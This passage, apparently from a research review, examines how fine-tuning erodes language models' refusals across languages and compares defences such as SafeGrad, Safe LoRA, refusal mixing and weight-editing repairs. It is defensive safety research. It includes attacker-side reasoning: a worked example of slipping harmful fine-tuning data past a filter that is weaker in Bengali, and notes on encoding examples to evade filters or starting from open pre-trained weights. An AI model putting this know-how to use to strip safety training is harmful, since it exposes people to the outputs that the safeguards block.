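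After harmful fine-tuning in English, 44% to 45% of answers were confused, so the harmful rate could not exceed about 56% even if the model refused nothing. In low-resource languages, a model's weak ability can be mistaken for safety. The same problem appears here, but in sentences that are partly English.

These results come from unfinished work, and the team reports neither the number of test prompts nor a check of the judge against human readers. The team also found that the results depended heavily on training settings. With a LoRA scale of 32, the harmful rate rose sharply after as few as 50 examples, while with a scale of 2 it stayed much lower.

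### Seeds, settings and benchmarks

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary when the same experiment is repeated. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca in English, repeating each run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of harmful requests after four epochs with one seed and 82% with another. Every seed left the model less safe than the original, though by different amounts. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, which usually varied more after fine-tuning than before.

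When the average change is small, chance can reverse it. Zhang and colleagues reported a small rise in the unsafe rate for Llama-3-8B, but three further training runs gave rates of 11.9%, 11.7% and 12.0%, slightly below the original 12.5%. The share of safe answers also fell in those runs, from 77% to between 71% and 72%, because more answers were invalid, meaning that they made no sense. Whether the model became safer therefore depends on how one counts invalid answers.

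The Korean rise in Tiny Aya is large compared with the variation between seeds. It was 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points for the three seeds. The published interval, 8.9 to 16.7, accounts only for the choice of prompts. A rough calculation from the spread between seeds gives a wider interval of about 7.5 to 17.9, which still excludes zero. The rise was also larger in Korean than in English at every learning rate and number of epochs the team tried.

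Technical choices can affect safety measurements as much as fine-tuning does. Developers often compress a model's weights to 4 bits each to save memory. One such method raised the original Tiny Aya's flagged rate in English by 5.5 points in a single run, while harmless fine-tuning had raised it by only 0.9 points. A researcher who tested the original model uncompressed and the fine-tuned model compressed could mistake the effect of compression for an effect of fine-tuning.

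The result can also depend on the benchmark. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and tested it on several sets of harmful English prompts. By the end of training, it gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more on a set of prompts they had selected for clearly harmful intent. They argue that many researchers choose training settings arbitrarily, and recommend instead training for a task with checkable answers and choosing the settings that do best on it, since a developer would probably release the resulting model. They also recommend measuring perplexity to catch models that no longer write coherent text.

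Safety measurements are also harder to interpret when a model is fine-tuned through a commercial service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI, the resulting model was less harmful than the original. They suspect that OpenAI applied extra safeguards during or after training. If so, outside researchers can't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning itself.

### What a sound multilingual test needs

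Developers need a baseline for every language, measured before fine-tuning with the same judge, answer length, temperature and weight format as the test afterwards. After fine-tuning, 17.9% of Tiny Aya's Korean answers were flagged, still fewer than the original Granite model's 19.2%, so the damage could be seen only by comparing Tiny Aya with its own baseline.

Evaluators should also test the model on harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning and score the answers with the same judge. This reveals over-refusal and any change in how often the judge wrongly flags harmless answers. People need to read some of the answers to tell these false alarms from harmful replies to innocent questions.

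Refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and confused answers should be counted separately. *IndicSafe* comes close, labelling answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Reporting only the unsafe rate can hide other problems, such as a large share of invalid answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o judged 87% of Qwen3-8B's Swahili answers invalid before the model had any fine-tuning.

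Human readers don't need to read every answer. Nearly all of the rise that reader A found came from the 53 prompts on which the guard had changed its verdict, so those are a good place to start. Readers also need to check a random sample of the rest to find harm that the guard missed both times. They should not know which model wrote each answer, and at least two should read the same answers to show how far people agree. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise, let human verdicts override the automatic judge's and found that people were still needed for subtle harms.

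The test should include languages that were not in the training data and use several training seeds. After fine-tuning in English, Korean and Chinese, Tiny Aya's refusals fell by an average of 4.9 points across six other languages, not counting Swahili. Nobody had checked the guard's judgments against those of human readers in any of those six. A team that cannot find such readers can still report how often the model refuses, but it has little basis for saying how harmful the remaining answers are.

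## Can a model be fine-tuned without losing safety across languages?

Developers can avoid much of the safety damage from ordinary fine-tuning, at least in small models. Several studies cut the rise in harmful answers by two thirds or more by reinforcing the model's refusals during fine-tuning. Nearly all of them tested safety only in English, though, and Hawkins and colleagues found that English tests can miss damage in other languages. In the main multilingual test, Nikkumbh and colleagues compared two defences on the model whose safety had declined in Korean.

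Most of these defences work only if whoever runs the training chooses to use them. They can protect a well-meaning developer from weakening a model's safety by accident. They can also protect a fine-tuning service from customers who upload harmful data, because the provider controls the training. Someone who downloads open weights can leave the defences out.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

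The fine-tuning loss covers only the new examples, so the simplest remedy is to add some harmful requests paired with refusals to the dataset. Forgetting how to refuse then raises the loss. Federico Bianchi and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and any developer or provider can do it with a few dozen to a few hundred examples.

Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data can preserve safety, but its effect depends on how much other data there is. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) added ten refusals to 100 harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. Afterward, only 1.2% of the model's responses to harmful requests lacked a standard refusal phrase, compared with 95.8% without the added refusals. Adding ten refusals to about 50,000 harmless Alpaca examples lowered the rate only from 86.7% to 80.0%.

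Refusals in the training data can also become less effective as the share of harmful examples grows. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews on 1,000 examples, some of them harmful, and added 100 safety examples. Llama Guard 3 labelled 3.1% of the model's answers to harmful prompts unsafe when 5% of the data was harmful, and 37.5% when 25% was.

### Gradient surgery

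Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad to handle such conflicts. At each training step it computes two gradients, one for the task loss (g_task) and one for a safety loss (g_safe). Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, so if g_task · g_safe is negative, a step that improves the task makes safety worse. SafeGrad then removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety:

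g′ = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

It updates the weights using g′ + ρg_safe, where ρ scales the safety gradient. If the task and safety gradients do not conflict, the task gradient stays unchanged.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_task = (1, −5) and g_safe = (1, 1). Their dot product is −4 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so:

g′ = (1, −5) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, −3)

The dot product of g′ with g_safe is zero, so a small step along g′ leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. Adding g_safe with ρ = 1 gives (4, −2), which improves both task performance and safety. Adding the two gradients without the surgery would give (2, −4), which still makes safety worse.

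SafeGrad's safety loss penalises any change from the probabilities that the original model gave to every possible next token on the safety prompts. Each example therefore carries more information than in ordinary refusal training, which uses only the text of the refusal. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad kept the unsafe-answer rate to 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for a version that imitated the refusal text.

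In the film-review experiment, SafeGrad held the rate between 3.3% and 4.4% whatever the share of harmful data, while unprotected training raised the rate to between 35% and 54%. Accuracy on the reviews fell by about half a point. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but all the tests were in English. The method also used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary training, partly because it runs the original model alongside the new one.

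It is less clear why the surgery should help when the data are harmless. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict. The similarity was −0.16 on entirely harmful data but 0.02 on harmless data, so on average there was no conflict to remove. Yet in *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested A-GEM, an older method that uses the same projection without adding g_safe, and found that it lowered the unsafe-answer rate of a Llama-2-7B model from 66.0% to 0.9% after harmless training on mathematics. There may still have been small conflicts at many steps, even though the average was near zero, and the two teams also used different models and tasks.

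### The test in Korean

Nikkumbh and colleagues tried both defences on Tiny Aya, with the same 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese that had raised its Korean flagged rate. For safety examples they used 47 of the original model's own refusals: 18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese. They ran SafeGrad with these, and separately mixed them into the training data either once or as five copies each. The results for the three seeds were:

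| Training | Korean answers flagged | Harmless English requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.2%, 15.5%, 18.9% | 7.2%, 6.0%, 6.0% |
| SafeGrad | 10.7%, 8.2%, 9.6% | 7.6%, 8.8%, 10.8% |
| 47 refusals, one copy | 9.3%, 8.6%, 8.2% | 14.0%, 14.4%, 15.2% |
| 47 refusals, five copies | 8.9%, 6.2%, 6.2% | 13.2%, 15.2%, 14.8% |

SafeGrad left the Korean rate 8.4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, but still 4.4 points above its starting level. Using five copies of the refusals lowered it by a further 2.7 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2. That comparison uses only the second and third seeds, because the team had seen the first seed's results before settling its rules. With five copies, the model's refusal rate on harmless English requests was also 5.2 points higher than with SafeGrad. A single copy caused about as much over-refusal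 as five.

The refusals used in training came from MultiJail, the benchmark also used to measure these results, but the team never trained and tested on the same prompt. Both defences also worked on the harmful prompts from XSTest. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the Korean rate on those prompts by 10.5 points. SafeGrad reduced that increase by 7.2 points, and training with five copies of the refusals reduced it by 8.5.

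Some of SafeGrad's protection extended to Swahili, which was in neither the training data nor the example refusals. The refusal rate for harmful Swahili prompts fell by 9.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but with SafeGrad it ended 4.6 points above the original model's. The model refused no more harmless Swahili requests than before. A developer may therefore not need example refusals in every language the model supports, though this evidence comes from only one language, in which the guard was least reliable.

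Neither method was best in every test. When the team trained Tiny Aya to summarise news, SafeGrad's Korean rate was not clearly lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Training with five copies of the refusals lowered the Korean rate by 5.6 points without harming the summaries, but the model's refusal rate on harmless English requests was 9.5 points higher than the original model's. On Granite 4.1, SafeGrad reduced the Korean rate from 40.3% to 15.1%, below the original 19.2%, but the model refused 22% to 25% of harmless English requests, compared with 9.6% before training.

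No person read any of the defended models' answers. Mixing teaches models explicit refusal phrases, which a guard recognises easily, so mixing's lead over SafeGrad may partly be due to how the guard scores answers. The team also tried each defence at only one setting. Giving safety more weight in SafeGrad might have lowered the Korean rate further, but also increased over-refusal.

### Pushing the update towards the aligned model

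Safe LoRA needs no safety examples. Hsu and colleagues assume that the difference between a model's pre-trained and assistant versions shows which changes to the weights made it safe. For each layer, they compute:

V = W(assistant) − W(pre-trained)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. After an ordinary LoRA run, the method compares each layer's correction, ΔW, with its transformed version, CΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a chosen threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW. Multiplying by C gives more weight to directions in which assistant training changed the layer a lot and suppresses the rest. It can also change the size of the correction, so this quick version is not a strict projection. The method requires both versions of the weights, which most developers who use open models have but customers of a closed service do not.

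When a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA brought the rate of unrefused requests back to the original model's 3.0%. This result is weak evidence for the method, because purely harmful data contain nothing worth learning and undoing the training would have worked just as well. A mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a fairer test. There, Safe LoRA lowered the rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the score for the summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. For a model trained on harmless Alpaca data, it lowered the rate from 86.7% to 6.7%.

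Other teams had less success with Safe LoRA. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film reviews with 10% harmful data, and it gave unsafe answers 72.4% of the time with Safe LoRA and 78.3% without. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on four newer models and four harmless tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, it cut the share of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On science questions, the safest version lost more than 6 points of accuracy and was barely safer. Qwen3-8B was less accurate and less safe on the science questions with Safe LoRA than without it.

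The method is limited by the quality of the direction it starts from, V. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf assistant version of Qwen-2 was not sufficient for constructing V. V also combines the effects of safety training with those of all the other training that turned the model into an assistant. If most of the safety training was in English, V may capture little about refusing in Bengali, and none of these experiments tested safety outside English.

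### Treating refusal as an older skill

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They adapted six methods from continual learning, where researchers have studied this problem for years. The service provider would apply them during the customer's fine-tuning.

The most reliable was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, the provider stores some harmful prompts along with z, the raw scores that the safe model gives to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, the model's current scores f(x) have to stay close to the stored ones:

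loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

This method resembles SafeGrad's safety loss without the gradient surgery. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses no safety data. It keeps the model's internal states on the customer's prompts close to those of the safe model. The team also tested Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data.

These are the unsafe-answer rates after training Llama-2-7B on mathematics, averaged over three English test sets. The last column shows over-refusal when 10% of the data was harmful:

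| Method | Harmless data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 18.0% |

LwF looks like the best compromise until a fifth of the fine-tuning data is harmful, when its unsafe-answer rate jumps to 55.6%. It would therefore be a reasonable choice for a developer who trusts the dataset, but not for a service that lets strangers supply the data. DER gave far fewer unsafe answers, though its accuracy in mathematics was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fifty safety examples worked nearly as well as 250.

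The starting model that Alssum and colleagues used probably makes the problem look worse than it usually is. They aligned it themselves with 10,000 examples, and it lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. When Cao and colleagues trained finished models on harmless mathematics, most refusals remained. Defences also rank differently from study to study. With 10% harmful data, the unsafe-answer rate under the defence Lisa was at most 6.6% in the study by Alssum and colleagues but 26.8% in the one by Yi and colleagues, who used other models and trained for ten epochs instead of three.

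### Several rounds of fine-tuning

A developer who adapts the same model repeatedly may lose a little safety each time. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn and measured safety after each. Their score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, and higher is better:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
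|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the model's probability of answering those examples correctly. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the effect. SafeAnchor then removes most of the task gradient's movement along those directions, even when the movement would not have harmed safety. After each round, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and retrains it briefly if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. Most of the benefit came from removing the movement, which on its own gave a score of 82.4 after three subjects.

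The published scores need an independent check. To average 91.4 over three tests, the original model must have scored at least 74 on each, including the truthfulness test, on which models of this size and age usually did much worse. Performance on the new subjects stayed within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA after three rounds.

The same erosion could occur when a team adds languages to a model one at a time. All five subjects and the tests were in English, so the experiment does not show whether directions found from English examples would protect refusals in the languages added earlier.

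### Screening the training data

A provider can also try to filter harmful examples out of the training data. The filter needs to work in every language that a customer might upload, because harmful examples it misses in one language can weaken refusals in the others.

In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training. Suppose an attacker needs to get that many past a filter that catches 95% of harmful examples in English and 60% in Bengali. The attacker would have to upload about 200 examples in English but only 25 in Bengali. These percentages are invented because providers seldom publish how their filters perform by language.

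The best available evidence comes from a closely related task, in which guard models judge answers. In Swahili, Qwen3Guard fell short of the agreement that Nikkumbh and colleagues required, and PolyGuard, a family of guards built for 17 languages, fell short in Korean. These results give little reason to trust a filter in languages where nobody has tested it.

Even an accurate filter would miss two kinds of dataset. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues showed that an attacker can encode harmful examples so that a filter does not recognise them. Harmless data can also weaken safety, and it contains nothing for a filter to catch. Nikkumbh and colleagues screened their instructions with Qwen3Guard, which removed 26 items, but fine-tuning on the remaining data still weakened safety in Korean.

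Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, screen harmless data by a different criterion. They measure how large a gradient each example produces in the aligned model and discard the examples with the largest. These are often questions with very short answers, where the target is far from what a talkative assistant would write. The team trained two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, chosen in three ways, and measured how often attacks from an English test set succeeded:

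| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Any developer with access to the weights can filter training examples by gradient size, and doing so requires no safety data. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients preserved more safety but lowered task scores by one or two points. The method could backfire when the aim is to teach the model a new language. A model predicts text poorly in a language it was barely trained on, so that text tends to produce large gradients, and the filter might discard the examples the developer needs most.

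### Hardening the model before release

Developers can try to make a model's refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate a short harmful fine-tune, see how it changes the model, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have less effect. TAR and Booster both work this way. Vaccine is a simpler, related method that trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs its internal representations.

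In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, Vaccine gave only modest protection against repeated harmless training. After training on three subjects, the safety score was 43.6 with no defence, 58.9 with Vaccine, and 67.4 with SafeGrad, which acts during the training itself. Rehearsal has a more basic weakness. It prepares the model for the attacks its maker simulated, but a real attacker can choose other data, train for longer, or remove refusals by changing other weights, as in Poppi and colleagues' freezing experiment.

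Safety pretraining starts much earlier, with the text a model first learns from. For SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote the unsafe parts of that text. They gave moderately unsafe pages safer wording and more context, and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to SafeLM and SmolLM2, its counterpart with ordinary pre-training, then fine-tuned both on harmless mathematics. After fine-tuning, SmolLM2 fulfilled an average of 14.2% of harmful English requests, up from 2.6%, while SafeLM fulfilled only 0.8%, up from 0.2%.

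SafeLM is also a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, hardly better than guessing, compared with 49.6% for SmolLM2, and some of its apparent safety may be an inability to help. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer its safety to ordinary models without the weakness. They had an ordinary model write responses to safety prompts and trained it towards the next-token probabilities that SafeLM gave at each point in those responses. A SmolLM2 trained this way kept its general ability and fulfilled 5.2% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, so weakness alone does not explain SafeLM's resistance. The benefit was smaller in Llama-3-8B, which fulfilled 11.9% with the transfer and 16.7% with ordinary safety training.

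The protection weakened when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. When 20% of the examples were harmful, the model that had learned from SafeLM was no safer than one with ordinary safety training. SafeLM itself did better, but it still gave harmful answers to 23.2% of a different set of test questions, and to 40.8% when 40% of the examples were harmful.

### When the attacker has the weights

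An attacker who downloads a model can skip the added refusals, the surgery and the filters. Many makers also publish the pre-trained version, which has had no safety training, so the attacker can often start from that instead of the assistant. Safe LoRA depends on that version being available. Of the defences above, only changes to pre-training carry over to it. SafeLM's results suggest that these changes slow an attacker down, but an attacker could use more than 40% harmful data.

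Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may be more durable than teaching it to refuse. Developers can do this by filtering the pre-training text, as the Deep Ignorance project did for hazardous biology. Shang and colleagues found that the filtered model answered 24.6% of hazardous biology questions correctly before fine-tuning on mathematics and 25.2% afterwards. For a model that had learned the material and then had it suppressed, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

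Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training text would in principle help in every language at once, since a model cannot reveal in Swahili what it never learned in any language. But the filter would have to cover every language, or the model could learn from Chinese pages what the developer had removed from the English ones. Training the filtered model on mathematics tests only whether the knowledge comes back by accident, whereas an attacker would train it on the missing biology.

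## Can lost safety be restored, or weak languages strengthened, afterwards?

A developer can often restore part of a fine-tuned model's lost safety, either by editing the weights directly or by training a small part of the model on refusals. Similar repairs can strengthen refusals in languages where they were weak from the start. Some of the reported gains are large, but models usually remain less safe in Bengali than in English, and one attempt to teach refusals in ten languages made models less safe. No research team reports how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests, and none tested whether a repair lasted through a separate later round of fine-tuning.

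### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repairs use arithmetic on weights. A task vector is the difference that fine-tuning made:

τ = θ_ft − θ_original

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding such a vector to a model tends to strengthen what the training taught, and that subtracting it tends to weaken it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, used the idea to restore refusals, in a method they call RESTA. They first made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. The safety vector is what the copy had lost, and a multiple of it goes back into any model fine-tuned from the same original:

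δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe

θ_repaired = θ_ft + γδ_safe

Suppose the aligned model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and the unsafe copy has (0.6, 2.1). The safety vector is (0.4, −0.1). A developer fine-tunes the aligned model on Hindi and gets (0.7, 2.5). With γ = 0.5, the value in the main experiments, the repaired model is (0.9, 2.45). The first weight has moved most of the way back to 1.0, while the second keeps nearly all of the change from Hindi training. If the change in the first weight had improved the model's Hindi, the repair would undo some of that improvement.

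The team tested RESTA on 550 harmful questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the shares of harmful answers, averaged over two models fine-tuned with LoRA on everyday instructions, one in English and one in a mixture of Chinese and English:

| Evaluation language | Original | After fine-tuning | After adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% |
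| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% |

The vector removed about 60% of the rise in English and Vietnamese, but only 44% in Chinese. The 100 questions used to build it came from the same set as the test questions, which probably makes the results look better than they are. But the rate also fell on a separate English test with different topics, from 18.2% to 5.9% averaged over five fine-tuning tasks. Raising γ may also help. For one Chinese-trained model, increasing it to about 1 brought safety close to its original level with little loss of task performance.

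In this study, performance fell only slightly at γ = 0.5, with the Chinese-trained LoRA model's score on a reasoning test going from 65.0 to 64.2. The drop was much larger when another team applied RESTA to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Its mathematics score fell from 15.1 to 2.9.

### Choosing which changes to undo

That comparison comes from Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*. Their method learns which of the fine-tuning changes to keep. In its simplest form:

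θ_repaired = θ_aligned + m ⊙ (θ_ft − θ_aligned)

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every weight. A value of 0 returns the weight to its aligned value, and a value of 1 keeps its fine-tuned value. In the two-weight example, a mask of (0, 1) gives (1.0, 2.5). The researchers train the mask on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so the repair needs safety data and some computation.

They aligned a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, fine-tuned it on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, and then repaired it. GPT-3.5 compared each answer to a harmful question with the answer of the model before any safety training. The score is wins minus losses, as a percentage of all comparisons:

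| Fine-tuning language | Aligned model | After fine-tuning | RESTA | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 76.2 | 40.0 | 59.2 | 86.2 |
| Hindi | 76.2 | 25.5 | 49.5 | 78.9 |
| English | 76.2 | 37.6 | 73.5 | 78.9 |

On a second set of questions, the repair was incomplete. The score averaged 8.4 after fine-tuning on five tasks and 33.7 after the repair, compared with 52.8 for the aligned model. The harmful questions also all appear to have been in English, so the experiment tests whether a developer can repair English refusals after training in Hindi, but doesn't show whether the model would refuse in Hindi.

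Yi and colleagues found that repeating the safety training improved safety but made models much worse at the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. On a model fine-tuned to write code, it brought the safety score back to 75.9 but cut the coding score from 12.8% to 2.7%. A version of the learned mask reached a safety score of 78.9 and kept the coding score at 12.3%. On a model fine-tuned for mathematics, repeating the safety training gave a better safety score than the mask, 67.5 against 60.6, but more than halved the mathematics score.

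### Swapping layers between two models

A developer who wants a good Korean assistant could train one copy of a model on Korean and another on safety, then build a third from parts of each. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, did this for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, starting from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each language expert trained on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in one language. The safety expert trained on about 2,000 safety examples, all in English. The merging rule has three steps:

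1. For each layer, measure how far each expert's weights moved, relative to the size of the original weights: n = ‖W_expert − W_original‖ / ‖W_original‖.
2. Divide n by that expert's total over all layers. This gives p, the layer's share of everything that the expert's training changed.
3. If the safety expert's share is larger by more than 0.001, use its layer. If the language expert's share is larger by more than 0.001, use that one. Otherwise, average the two layers.

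For instance, if a layer accounts for 3.4% of the safety expert's change and 3.0% of the language expert's, the difference is 0.004 and the merged model takes the safety expert's layer. Because the rule compares shares, the merged model does not take every layer from an expert just because it trained on more data. A second version applies the same rule separately to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

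The rule assumes that the layers training changes most are the ones that matter most. Poppi and colleagues found that a score combining the size of a change with the gradient of the loss identified the weights behind harmful answers better than size alone, so a better rule may be possible.

The unsafe-answer rates on MultiJail, with Qwen3Guard as the judge, were:

| Model and language | Original | Language expert | Safety expert | Merged by layer |
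|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1, Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 16.6% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1, Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1, Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3, Korean | 11.0% | 40.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3, Bengali | 17.0% | 20.1% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 27.2% | 27.9% | 31.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3, Telugu | 33.5% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

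Merging reversed the damage from Korean training in both models. In Llama-3.1 it also left all four languages safer than in the original model. In Qwen3 the merged model was clearly safer than the original only in Korean, and in Swahili it was no safer than the language expert. Mixing the safety examples into the language data worked less well than merging. It gave average rates of 26.0% in Llama-3.1 and 25.8% in Qwen3, compared with 18.7% and 21.5% for the merged models.

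The Swahili rates are not very reliable. For the Llama-3.1 language expert, Qwen3Guard gave a rate of 17.8%, while a second judge, Gemma 3, gave 58.5%. On 50 Swahili prompts, the two judges agreed with human labels 64% and 70% of the time, and the human labelers worked from Korean translations.

In Llama-3.1 the safety expert alone was safer on average than the merged model, at 16.0%. Merging is therefore worth the trouble only if it keeps language skills that the safety expert lacks. Shin and Hwang measured general ability with three tests in the same languages, except that the knowledge test did not cover Telugu. Llama-3.1's average scores were:

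| Test | Original | Language expert | Safety expert | Merged by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 37.3 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| Reading | 55.1 | 56.3 | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics | 51.5 | 48.8 | 48.7 | 50.2 |

The merged model held up well, but the language expert was worse than the original on two of the three tests. These scores can't show whether merging preserves the benefits of language training, because they show hardly any benefit from it. A test of how well each model writes Korean or Telugu would be more useful.

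### Editing safety neurons in one calculation

Some models refuse reliably in English but not in Bengali even before anyone fine-tunes them. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, try to close this gap without training. They take neurons whose activity separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and look for a change Δ to those neurons' weights that makes a harmful Bengali prompt activate them as its English version does:

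minimise over Δ: ‖X_harm Δ − D‖² + γ‖X_safe Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X_harm holds the neurons' inputs on harmful prompts in the weaker languages, and X_safe holds their inputs on harmless prompts. D is the gap between the English activations and the current ones. The first term closes the gap, the second discourages any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The problem has a closed-form solution, so a single calculation gives the best Δ. The researchers also restrict Δ to a low rank, as LoRA does.

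A single weight illustrates the trade-off. If the harmful input is 2, the harmless input is 1 and the gap is 4, with γ = 1 and λ = 0, the expression to minimize is (2Δ − 4)² + Δ². Its minimum is at Δ = 1.6, which closes 3.2 of the gap and shifts the harmless activation by 1.6. Without the second term, Δ would be 2, which would close the whole gap but shift the harmless activation by 2. A real layer has thousands of inputs, so an edit can act mainly on those that harmless prompts seldom use.

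Liang and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 313 harmful prompts per language. They compared the edit with MPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers as strongly in other languages as in English. The table gives the number of unsafe answers for two of the models:

| Model and language | Original | Edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
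| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

The edit reduced unsafe answers on average in every model, but answers in Hebrew became slightly less safe in both Llama models. After the edit, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 19% of the Bengali prompts unsafely. MPO did better than the edit in all five Qwen models but worse in both Llama models. Combining the two gave the best average in every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B, where MPO alone left slightly fewer unsafe answers.

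General ability mostly held steady. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than half a point in mathematics and in general knowledge, though Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 27.5 to 25.1 in mathematics. The choice of example prompts had a much larger effect. The method uses two sets, and computing the edit for Llama-3.2-1B from just one of them lowered its mathematics score from 18.6 to 11.0 with one set and to 0.1 with the other.

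### Training only the shared safety neurons

The two teams that searched for safety neurons shared between languages also tried training them. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang and colleagues translated 802 harmful English prompts and their safe answers into several languages. They fine-tuned models on the result but updated only the English safety neurons, about 0.5% to 0.6% of the weights. Xie and colleagues used a form of LoRA that can change the output of the shared neurons alone:

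output = Wu + M ⊙ (α/r)BAu

Here u is the input to the layer, and M is 1 for neurons in the safety kernel and 0 for the rest. Both methods greatly reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail:

| Evaluation language | Original | Zhang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Chinese | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Korean | 30.5% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
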